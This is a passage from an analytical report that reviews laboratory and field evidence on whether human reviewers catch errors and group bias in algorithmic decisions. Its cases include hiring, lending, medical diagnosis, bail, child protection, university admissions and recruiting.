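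In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as job and loan applicants. To simulate a job, each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 experimental units, worth €4.30, which an imaginary project turned into 300, and then decided how much to repay. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant would perform as an employee or a borrower.

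They used these results to train models that predicted whether an applicant would be among the top 30 percent. A "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The team had first tried bias-removal software, but could not get satisfactory results when protecting both traits at once. Leaving the traits out is a crude form of fairness, for the reasons Kleinberg and his co-authors gave, and the fair AI still used age. The fair AI was less accurate, at 84.5 percent against about 91.5 percent for the generic AI.

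In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The researchers paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third decided without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one.

The researchers told people given the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told people given the fair AI that relying on it ensured they would not discriminate on protected characteristics. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic as well as an overall grade, so someone using the generic AI might see two minus signs beside "Female".

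The researchers had announced the skew and the grades showed it, so noticing it (premise 3 of the argument) was not a problem here. The experiment tested whether people who know about a skew act on it. The deciders did not, and followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), adds that deciders even rated the two AIs as equally fair. How much people said they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how much they had actually relied on it, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask reviewers whether they exercise independent judgement.

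The AI changed who was chosen. Without it, deciders somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, it became a preference against women, and Italians were also disadvantaged. The two publications differ on how widespread this reversal was. The conference paper reports it for the whole sample, while the text of the full report describes it among male deciders and, more generally, a reduced bias against men. The safest reading is that the generic AI pushed choices towards men, strongly enough to reverse the original preference in part of the sample. In the full report, the individual grades for gender had only a marginal influence, whereas those for nationality clearly moved choices towards Germans.

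### Why the researchers call it algorithm aversion

The advice had this effect even though people mostly ignored it. When the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, deciders chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had ignored the grades altogether. But the generic AI repeatedly marked women down, so its slight influence on each pair added up over some 11,000 choices made with AI support. Individual deciders could not have seen this effect in 12 pairs.

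Gaudeul and colleagues call the low uptake algorithm aversion because it cost the deciders money. The bankers with the generic AI chose applicants who repaid about 110 units on average, and the applicants it recommended would have repaid about 120. The personnel staff with the generic AI chose people who had solved about 60 sums, while the people it recommended had solved 65. Without AI, neither profession did significantly better than someone choosing at random. Access to either AI did not improve their results.

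The label "aversion" fits, but it may suggest more than the data show. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so the results could reflect either distrust of algorithms or reluctance to take anyone's advice. Deciders also had no way to discover that the AI was good at the task. Their aversion did not work as a safeguard either, because they discounted the generic AI and the fair one equally, while a cautious reviewer would have rejected the generic one more often.

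The payments also gave deciders a financial reason to follow the generic AI's discriminatory recommendations, which were worth more than the fair AI's (120 units against 115 in banking, and 65 sums against 61 in hiring). A bank's loan officer might similarly gain from using a predictive but unlawful criterion.

### Loyalty to the employer

Interviews with 13 of the professionals, nine Italian and four German, suggest why a known skew might not trouble a reviewer. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of their own sense of fairness when the two conflicted. In the full report by Gaudeul and colleagues, one participant from the finance sector wanted to know whether to take the candidate's perspective or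 the bank's, and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

The interviewees also wanted guidance on when to override the AI. They thought their strength was judging individual circumstances, such as how a candidate had come across at interview, and that the AI was poorly suited to this. That is a reasonable view of what case review is for, but it gives a reviewer no obvious occasion to object that the model scores women lower in general, particularly if the reviewer takes the model's criteria to be the employer's policy.

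Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, and the interviews came after the experiment, so they offer only a possible explanation of the choices. They still bear on premise 4, because the argument assumes that people who can tell a wrong imbalance from a justified one will treat it as theirs to correct. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the Commission unit behind the study, concludes that the checks need to move from the individual overseer to the organisation and its monitoring of outcomes. The experiment supports the advice not to rely on individual overseers, but it did not test whether monitoring by the organisation works better.

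### Equally good candidates and a biased shortlist

The professionals in Italy and Germany mostly relied on their own judgment. In an American experiment, Kyra Wilson, Sim and colleagues found that people followed biased recommendations almost exactly (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025).

The researchers recruited American adults online and analysed the choices of 528. Each participant screened applicants for four vacancies in either high-status occupations, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, or low-status ones, such as housekeeper or usher. For each vacancy, participants saw five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with names and student associations that signalled their race. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers used ratings from a separate group of people to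 make these four candidates about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and was included to check whether participants were paying attention.

Participants had no AI recommendations for the first vacancy. For the other three, in random order, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had set. Neutral recommendations named one white candidate and one from the other group. Severely biased ones named both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Moderately biased ones favoured one race at rates the team had measured in three real language models, or favoured the other race at those same rates. Nobody told the participants that the AI might be biased.

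Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who chose only qualified candidates had to pick two of one race and one of the other. The table shows how often the majority was white.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
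| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices differed from its choices by no more than chance would explain. When it was severely biased, they departed from its choices somewhat but still followed them in 85 to 91 percent of cases. If white candidates were the majority of those selected 90 percent of the time, each white candidate would have a 95 percent chance of an interview, compared with 55 percent for each equally qualified candidate from the other group.

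The University of Washington's news release about the experiment, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), quotes Kyra Wilson as saying that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious. That is accurate, but participants had little chance of noticing the moderate bias, because each saw only one shortlist from the moderately biased AI and the bias existed only in the rates across hundreds of shortlists. The four qualified candidates had also been chosen so that no résumé gave a reason to prefer one over another. The situation is nearly the same as that of the 200 borderline loan files, except that participants also had a recommendation to break the tie. Following it was a sensible way to choose between equal candidates, but doing so carried the AI's full bias into their decisions.

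The severe condition is better evidence that reviewers fail to notice or correct bias, because an attentive person could see that both recommended candidates were white and both of the others were Black. Even so, one such shortlist is weak evidence that a model is biased. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the ten percent or so who went against the recommendations had spotted the bias or just liked another résumé better.

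Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were still influenced by them. When the AI was severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 percent less likely to select a white majority than they were without AI. Neither hiring experience nor knowledge of AI in recruitment made a detectable difference.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues discarded 345 of 2,300 trials because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, then another 429 because of a mistake in the recommendations shown to the first wave. They disclose both exclusions, which are unlikely to explain effects as large as those that remained. The results describe people who were paying attention, but inattentive reviewers would probably be no better at resisting a biased shortlist.

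Both hiring experiments give some support for repairing the model instead of relying on the reviewer, because changing the model changed the final decisions. Neutral recommendations led to balanced choices in the American experiment, and the fair AI removed the preference for women in the European one. The effect was incomplete, since German deciders still favoured German applicants even when the AI ignored nationality.

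### A model that got steadily worse

The skew in the hiring experiments was hard to see from a handful of cases, but a trial in medical diagnosis used a much larger fault. Schlicker, Langer and their co-authors had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The team collected the data between October 2023 and May 2024. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

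Participants received a recommendation with each recording, and the instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96 percent. The researchers had set the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, and then none. In the last block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something had broken.

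Participants using the AI classified 81 percent of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58 percent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone, so their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. In the later blocks they did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it.

In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy was the share of recommendations that people rejected. People accepted about 42 percent. Anyone who had realised that the recommendations were all wrong could have scored full marks by always giving the opposite answer.

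After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, the number rose to 18.

Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. The researchers expected this to help, because people who had already committed to an answer should notice when the AI disagreed. Instead, this group did worse in the final block, with 52 percent correct against 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their disagreements with the AI should have given them good evidence of a problem. A participant who could classify four in five recordings correctly without help would have disagreed with the AI on two or three of the first ten recordings and on eight of the last ten.

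The researchers suggest that the doctors drew the wrong conclusion from these disagreements and doubted themselves, apparently because they had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate. In the group that judged first, doctors' confidence in their initial diagnoses fell before their trust in the AI did, even though those diagnoses did not become less accurate. The researchers call this interpretation tentative, which is appropriate with 24 people per group. The mismatched pictures also make the last block hard to interpret, because a strange recording might disrupt a doctor's judgement as well as warn of a fault.

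The trial measured errors, not unfairness, because the AI failed for everyone. It is still relevant to premise 3 because most reviewers missed the AI's drop from nine correct answers in ten to none, even though they could check each recommendation by listening for themselves. That drop is far easier to detect than the gaps between groups that an analyst usually looks for.

### Why people over-rely in one experiment and under-rely in another

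| | Joint Research Centre | University of Washington | Heart sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers knew about the AI | Whether it used gender and nationality | Nothing about bias | A stated accuracy of 96% |
| Grounds in the case for disagreeing | Applicants differed in several ways | Almost none | The sound itself |
| Reward for a good choice | Yes | No, a flat fee | None described |
| How far they followed the AI | About 55% at its strongest | 85–91% under severe bias | Accepted 42% of wrong advice in the last block |

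The task probably explains much of the difference. In the American experiment the candidates were equal, so only a recommendation set them apart. The European decision-makers saw applicants who differed in age, education and income, and had opinions about all three. Earlier research reviewed by Kyra Wilson and colleagues suggests that people over-rely less when a task is easy. According to an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, people rely too much or too little depending on whether they see a task as objective or subjective. Classifying a heart sound has a right answer that an expert machine might identify. Choosing a colleague feels like a matter of judgement, yet the American participants deferred most on that task, so this distinction cannot explain the conflicting results by itself.

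Financial incentives do not explain the difference either. The European professionals mostly did not follow the AI, although they had a financial reason to, while the Americans followed it without one. For the Americans, a flat fee and a four-minute limit may have made the recommended names a convenient shortcut. The experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of pay.

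The European deciders chose without learning how their applicants had performed. In the interviews and workshops, several professionals said that seeing results would help them decide how far to trust an AI. Practice without useful feedback may teach little. The article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

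People may also follow advice only when it agrees with what they already wanted. A reviewer who does this will look too trusting in one case and too sceptical in the next. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review article, describes doctors who dismiss correct suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that fit it. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) reported in *'Just Like I Thought'* that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. This kind of review is especially bad for the fairness of the overall pattern, because a reviewer who dislikes a group will accept the model's errors against that group and correct the errors in its favour.

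Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this happened in their experiment, with deciders overriding the fair AI to suit their own preferences and following the generic AI more when it agreed with them. Their data support this only partly. The generic AI did shift men's choices towards male applicants more than it shifted women's. But the preferences deciders had stated beforehand influenced their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. It looks more as if preferences and the AI's grades influenced choices separately than as if people picked the advice that suited them. In the American experiment, neither participants' stated beliefs about race and status nor their scores on a test of unconscious associations predicted how they responded to the AI.

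*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In one, participants followed advice more when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, and it made no difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The effect was absent when the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert.

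The doctors in the heart-sound trial both under-relied and over-relied on models within a single session, overriding a good one too often and a bad one too seldom. The European professionals gave the same weight to advice they knew to be discriminatory as to advice they knew was not. In signal detection terms, these reviewers differed from the American ones in how readily they disagreed, but they all had trouble telling good advice from bad. Urging such reviewers to be more sceptical would mainly change how often they override a model, and would do little to help them choose the right cases.

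### What short tasks leave out

The reviewers in these experiments earned little, about €4.40 on average for the European bankers and about €6 for the personnel staff, and their careers did not depend on their answers. A real recruiter may have to defend a choice to a manager, a works council or a court, which could produce more care or more deference to the software. Real loan officers and doctors can also ask questions. Several of the European professionals objected that the experiment gave them too little information and that some of it was irrelevant, such as a borrower's education or a job applicant's income. The doctors had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information.

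Some of these gaps make the experiments look too pessimistic about professional review, but others make them look too optimistic. Schlicker and her co-authors point out that fatigue, time pressure and competing duties would make oversight harder in a clinic, and that a real malfunction may be intermittent or subtler than the one in their experiment. Months of working with a reliable system could also raise reviewers' trust in it and weaken the skill they need to check it.

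The samples also limit the conclusions. The American participants were not professional recruiters, and they judged only male candidates with computer-written résumés. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, said in the University of Washington release that this was partly because real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain. The European experiment recruited working professionals, 44 percent of whom had more than five years' experience, but it asked them to estimate how well strangers could add numbers.

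The main limitation of these experiments is that the tasks were short. Participants saw four shortlists, 12 pairs or 40 recordings, whereas detecting a gap of ten percentage points in selection rates takes hundreds of cases per group. A recruiter who uses the same software for a year sees enough candidates to become suspicious, and may hear from colleagues or rejected applicants who already suspect a skew. None of the three newer experiments gave reviewers a table of past decisions by group or the power to change the model, so their poor results are evidence against case review but don't test pattern review.

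## Field studies: judges, caseworkers, recruiters and admissions officers

Field studies follow reviewers in their real jobs, with the information and accountability that short laboratory tasks leave out. Researchers have less control in the field and can rarely deliberately introduce a fault into a live system. A few teams have assigned scores at random, however, and their trials deserve the most weight.

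### Two scores for the same applicant

Deliberately showing reviewers worse scores would be the most direct test of whether they pass on a model's errors, but it would be unfair to the people scored. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this by using two models that were about equally accurate but often disagreed about the same person.

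The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university in 2022. Both models predicted the chance of admission from the university's past decisions, one using the previous year's applicants and the other using the previous two years'. Each produced a score from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73 percent of applicants, and the average difference was about 1.5 points. Each file showed one of the two scores, chosen at random, and the admissions officers did not know which model it came from.

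Among the 14,305 applicants with conflicting scores, the university admitted about 4.4 percent when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). When the two scores were further apart, the estimated effect varied between positive and negative with no clear pattern. However, the data do not rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would raise a 4 percent chance of admission by a quarter.

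Because the draw was random, this is causal evidence that the arbitrary choice between two models had little influence on who got in. Lee and colleagues do not call it proof of oversight. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but treated small differences as noise. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and either could hold even if no one checked a score for errors.

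Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores influenced decisions. But the models predicted what this office would decide, so the rates would have risen even if no officer had seen the scores. Both models also learned from the office's past decisions. If past officers had marked down some group of applicants, both models could have learned to do the same, and comparing them would not reveal it.

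### A risk score before the judge

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

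*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports preliminary results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. The judge released 705 of 948 people without cash bail when given the score, and 705 of 943 when not. The score also had little effect on racial differences in the decisions. There were hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes.

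Identical totals could still conceal better choices about whom to release. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested this with interim data from the same trial. As with the New York frisks, some outcomes are missing: when a judge demands bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without it. Suppose we count it as a false positive when the judge demands bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Then

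false positives = everyone who would have stayed out of trouble if released − those the judge released who did

The first term on the right is unknown, but random assignment makes it equal, on average, in the two halves of the trial. It therefore cancels when the researchers subtract one half's false-positive rate from the other's, so they can tell whether the score reduced errors without knowing how many there were.

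It did not detectably reduce them. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases where the judge had not seen it and 75.5 percent where the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge better at choosing when to depart from it. Yet following it in every case would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions, mainly because it would have meant demanding bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. The judge had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and time in the area. This information may explain the judge's advantage, but the trial did not vary it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) also points out that the trial evaluated only one judge.

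In a later trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, judges decided from written files, with no hearing and no lawyers present. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests and found that these judges were much harsher than the tool, whereas the Dane County judge had usually been more lenient than it. When judges couldn't see the score, they imposed cash bail where the tool would have recommended release in 52.7 percent of all cases, compared with 46.1 percent when they could see it. Among only the cases where the tool's recommendation was release, they imposed cash bail about 80 percent of the time without seeing the score and about 72 percent of the time after seeing it.

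The Utah score therefore shifted decisions towards release, although judges still rejected most of its recommendations to release. Whether the shift was an improvement depends partly on values. In the analysis by Imai and colleagues, the case for showing judges the score is stronger the more harmful one considers cash bail to be.

### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

The best-known evidence that reviewers catch a model's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide whether to "screen in" a report of suspected child abuse or neglect, which means sending someone to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later found that a technical fault had fed the model wrong values, often zeros. Most of the resulting scores were close to correct,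 but some were far off.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of the calls whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15 percent in the second. So the extra investigations do not look like random departures from the score.

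Workers also overrode some scores that were too high. The system labelled the riskiest calls "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the label. They screened in 66 percent of all labelled calls, but only 57 percent of those labelled by mistake. Below the top scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign that workers corrected overestimates. The workers' corrections mostly protected children whose risk the model had underestimated, and did less to spare families an unnecessary investigation.

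Workers could screen in more of the underrated children because they had heard the caller's allegation and could look up the correct records, information the model lacked. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. This doesn't show that they recognised when a score was wrong. A worker who decided from the call and the records alone would also have screened in more of these children, because they really were at higher risk. The workers did not ignore the score altogether, since their decisions followed the risk estimates more closely after the tool arrived. But the study is retrospective, and it can't separate spotting an error from relying on better information.

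The fault was also unusually easy to correct for, because the records were accurate and checking them helped. But if a model gives families worse scores because past caseworkers reported their neighbourhood more often, the records contain the same skew and will appear to support the score. Workers also do not seem to have discovered the fault itself by overriding scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered it if the screen had also shown the model's inputs.

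### Who narrowed the racial gap?

The most favourable figure on group differences also comes from Allegheny County. According to Lee and colleagues, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found a gap of 9 percent between the screen-in rates of Black and white children when workers used their judgement. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percent.

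The second figure is hypothetical, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone. The comparison also leaves out what the same workers would have done without any tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. They found that the screen-in rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, with no significant change in the disparity. That doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because workers may have rejected much of the skew that the algorithm would have introduced while keeping roughly the gap they already had.

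Later research attributes some of the reduction in racial disparities to the algorithm. Two studies cited by Grimon and Mills, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) and Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024), found that disparities in child-protection decisions fell when workers had algorithmic support. Both used methods similar to a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the time could have contributed.

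Grimon and Mills ran a stronger test in a large Colorado county, with a tool modelled on Allegheny's. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For 17 months the researchers randomly assigned households, with 4,681 children in all, to have a score available or not. The score, again from 1 to 20, estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. It was based on the family's past contact with child protection, not on the current allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Teams could ignore the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

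Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injury by 21 percent, without increasing the overall number of investigations. A broader index of harm, built from hospital records, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Without the score, teams investigated Black children much more often than others, even after the researchers allowed for risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Access to the score therefore seems to have corrected a skew in the teams' own decisions. But Black children made up less than 4 percent of the sample, or about 170 children, and the researchers urge caution about this result.

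They also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided. In that simulation, workers with the score did better than the score alone and investigated Hispanic and low-income children less disproportionately. The workers and the score may therefore have corrected different faults in each other. The trial provides causal evidence that the score helped workers, at least in this county, but the evidence that workers improved on the score depends on the simulation's assumptions. A similar trial elsewhere, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), could not measure the effect on children because COVID-related disruption and its method of randomisation had reduced its statistical power too much.

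### When discretion widens a gap

A reform in Kentucky made the risk score the basis of a default bail recommendation, which judges could override. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that the racial gap in detention grew after the change. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of the findings, this had two causes. When the tool rated defendants as low or moderate risk, judges overrode its recommendation more often if the defendant was Black. Judges in counties with a larger white population also followed the recommendations more closely.

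The second cause can produce a gap even if no judge treats white and Black defendants differently. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 low-risk defendants whom the tool recommends for release. In the first county, 900 are white and 100 are Black, and judges follow the recommendation 90 percent of the time for both groups. In the second, 500 are white and 500 are Black, and judges follow it 60 percent of the time for both groups. Across both counties, judges release 1,110 of 1,400 white defendants, or 79 percent, and 390 of 600 Black defendants, or 65 percent. An analyst would find this gap in the combined records but equal release rates within each county.

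In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how judges in Virginia used risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But according to the review article *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), judges were more lenient than the tool advised with defendants who were young, married or employed, and they gave Black defendants longer sentences than its advice implied.

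These departures are hard to sort into good and bad. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool scores them as riskier, but many judges also think a young person deserves a lighter sentence, which is a legitimate reason to disagree with a prediction. The longer sentences for Black defendants have no such obvious defence. They could partly reflect circumstances missing from the data, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think they may be due to bias against an out-group. A rule that simply protects judges' freedom to override the tool lets them act on either kind of reason.

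Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice on whom to divert from prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have risen slightly. To estimate that increase, they had to assume that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned people for good reasons that the score did not capture, the true increase would be larger.

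*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies bail decisions in courts that assign cases to judges at random, so the judges receive comparable defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of the 62 judges made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. To find out why, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang collected details from case reports that the algorithm had not used. Adding these details to a model of the judges' decisions improved its predictions for the successful judges and worsened them for the unsuccessful ones.

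The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. Both groups had more information than the algorithm, but the successful judges seem to have been better at telling which parts of it mattered. Random assignment makes the comparison of the two groups' results credible, but this explanation for the difference is only suggestive, particularly with so few judges.

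### Recruiters and a list that favoured men

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can consult or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared the results over 27 months and 58,765 vacancies. They divided the selection rate for women by the selection rate for men, so 1 means parity and a lower figure means women are under-represented.

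| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (its top candidates, as many as recruiters contacted) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who consulted the list, then searched further | 0.854 |

The recruiters could not see candidates' names, photos or sex, so they can't have balanced a shortlist by counting the women on it. The algorithm may have learned its preference for men from an earlier period when recruiters did see names and photos. The ratio was 0.791 among the candidates recruiters contacted from the algorithm's list, and 0.876 among those they then found themselves. It also rose at each stage from candidates viewed to clicked on to contacted. Kaya and Bogers think this is because closer attention leads to fairer choices, although other differences between the stages could also explain it.

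There is fairly good evidence that recruiters reduced the algorithm's skew. For the vacancies where they consulted its list, the algorithm's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, while the people contacted had a ratio of 0.854. The evidence that using the list made recruiters fairer than they would otherwise have been is much weaker, because they chose when to consult it, partly based on how difficult a vacancy looked and its industry. The algorithm's top candidates were slightly more balanced for these vacancies than overall, which suggests that the vacancies themselves may have differed.

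The ratio also compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, whether or not they could do the job. Kaya and Bogers looked within occupations and found that recruiters favoured men in about 85 percent of them, including childcare, where most of the available CVs came from women. The overall ratio can therefore improve even when many shortlists are skewed.

### Information, feedback, time and authority

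These studies make different comparisons, and random assignment supports only some of them.

| Setting | Comparison | Random assignment? | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County bail | Judge with score or without | Yes | Little effect on racial gap |
| Colorado child protection | Teams with score or without | Yes | Fewer investigations of low-scoring Black children |
| Colorado child protection | Teams with score or score alone | No, simulation | Smaller gaps with teams |
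| Allegheny child protection | Workers with score or score alone | No | Racial gap of 9%, not 20% |
| Kentucky bail | Before and after the reform | No | Racial gap grew |
| Danish recruiting | Recruiters with list or list alone | No | Smaller gap with recruiters |

The randomised trials in the table test whether a model improves people's decisions. The claim that people correct a model's skew between groups relies on simulations and non-randomised comparisons. The admissions experiment comes closest to testing that claim directly because it varied the score itself, but its two models were not designed to differ in fairness. The laboratory experiments randomly assigned participants a fair or an unfair model. No trial here did this with experienced reviewers, because it would have harmed real applicants.

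With that limit in mind, the best-supported condition is that the reviewer has relevant information the model lacks. Child-protection workers had the current allegation, and the judge in Dane County had accounts of the arrest and the person's ties to the area. Lee and colleagues describe a similar result from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where Schechtman and colleagues (2025) estimated that advisers had plausibly used context the algorithm lacked in about two-thirds of their interventions with students. The unsuccessful bail judges show that extra information can also mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise an earlier bail study in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. The judges often released high-risk people charged with minor offences and treated low-risk people charged with serious ones as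 dangerous.

Feedback might teach reviewers which details to trust, but none of these studies varied it. Bail judges also get one-sided feedback, because they may hear about a released person who commits a crime but can never learn that a jailed person would have stayed out of trouble. Jobindex recruiters see whether candidates respond positively. Among those who consulted the list, the balance between men and women improved over the 27 months, which Kaya and Bogers tentatively attribute to recruiters learning the list's strengths and weaknesses. In Virginia, judges came to use the scores less over time. Long experience with a tool therefore does not always lead to growing dependence on it, which was one worry raised by the laboratory work.

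There is less evidence on how time affects review. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers suggest that this explains why the ratio varied from month to month, but they did not test it. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each family and still made good use of the score. It may have saved them time by summarising a history they would otherwise have had to look up, and their notes suggest that they talked more about what had changed in the family. They also decided as a group, and the score improved equity more in larger teams, although the county did not assign workers to teams at random.

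Reviewers had the authority to override the algorithm both where review succeeded and where it failed. Colorado's teams could freely ignore the score, and Allegheny's workers overrode labels even when doing so required a supervisor's approval. Kentucky's judges were also free to override, and they used that freedom more harshly against Black defendants. Reviewers need this authority to correct anything, but it does not determine whose cases they will correct.

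## Records and inquiries: what reviewers did in deployed systems

Most organisations never run a trial of their reviewers, so outsiders learn about the reviewers' work from logs, audits, court files and public inquiries. The most common figure in these records is the override rate, the share of a model's outputs that reviewers change.

### What an override rate leaves open

A low override rate may mean that the model is good or that reviewers are barely checking it. Suppose reviewers change 100 of a model's 10,000 decisions, or 1 percent. The model may have made only 100 mistakes, all of which the reviewers caught, or it may have made 2,000, of which they caught one in twenty and missed 1,900.

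To tell the two offices apart, a manager could have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output. If those staff were always right, they would disagree with the model in about 3 of 300 cases at the good office and about 60 of 300 at the bad one. But staff also make mistakes, so the manager would need to know how the cases turned out, or at least have someone else review the disagreements.

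The time spent on each case also helps show what a reviewer did, because it limits how much they can have read, although a slow reviewer may still be inattentive. Appeals provide a fresh opinion on the decision, but only for people who appeal.

A high override rate isn't reassuring either. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that staff in Ontario changed a standard risk tool's ratings of offenders in 15.4 percent of cases, and 94.1 percent of those changes raised the risk level. The changed ratings generally predicted reoffending less well than the originals, and override rates differed by gender and race. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Lowenkamp, Cohen and colleagues (2020) found that overrides by officers supervising people in the US federal system did not improve prediction.

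### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" by how employable they seemed. About a third were assigned the lowest profile, which in practice meant almost no help. The software scored 24 items, eight from existing records and the rest from an interview with a counsellor, who could change the result.

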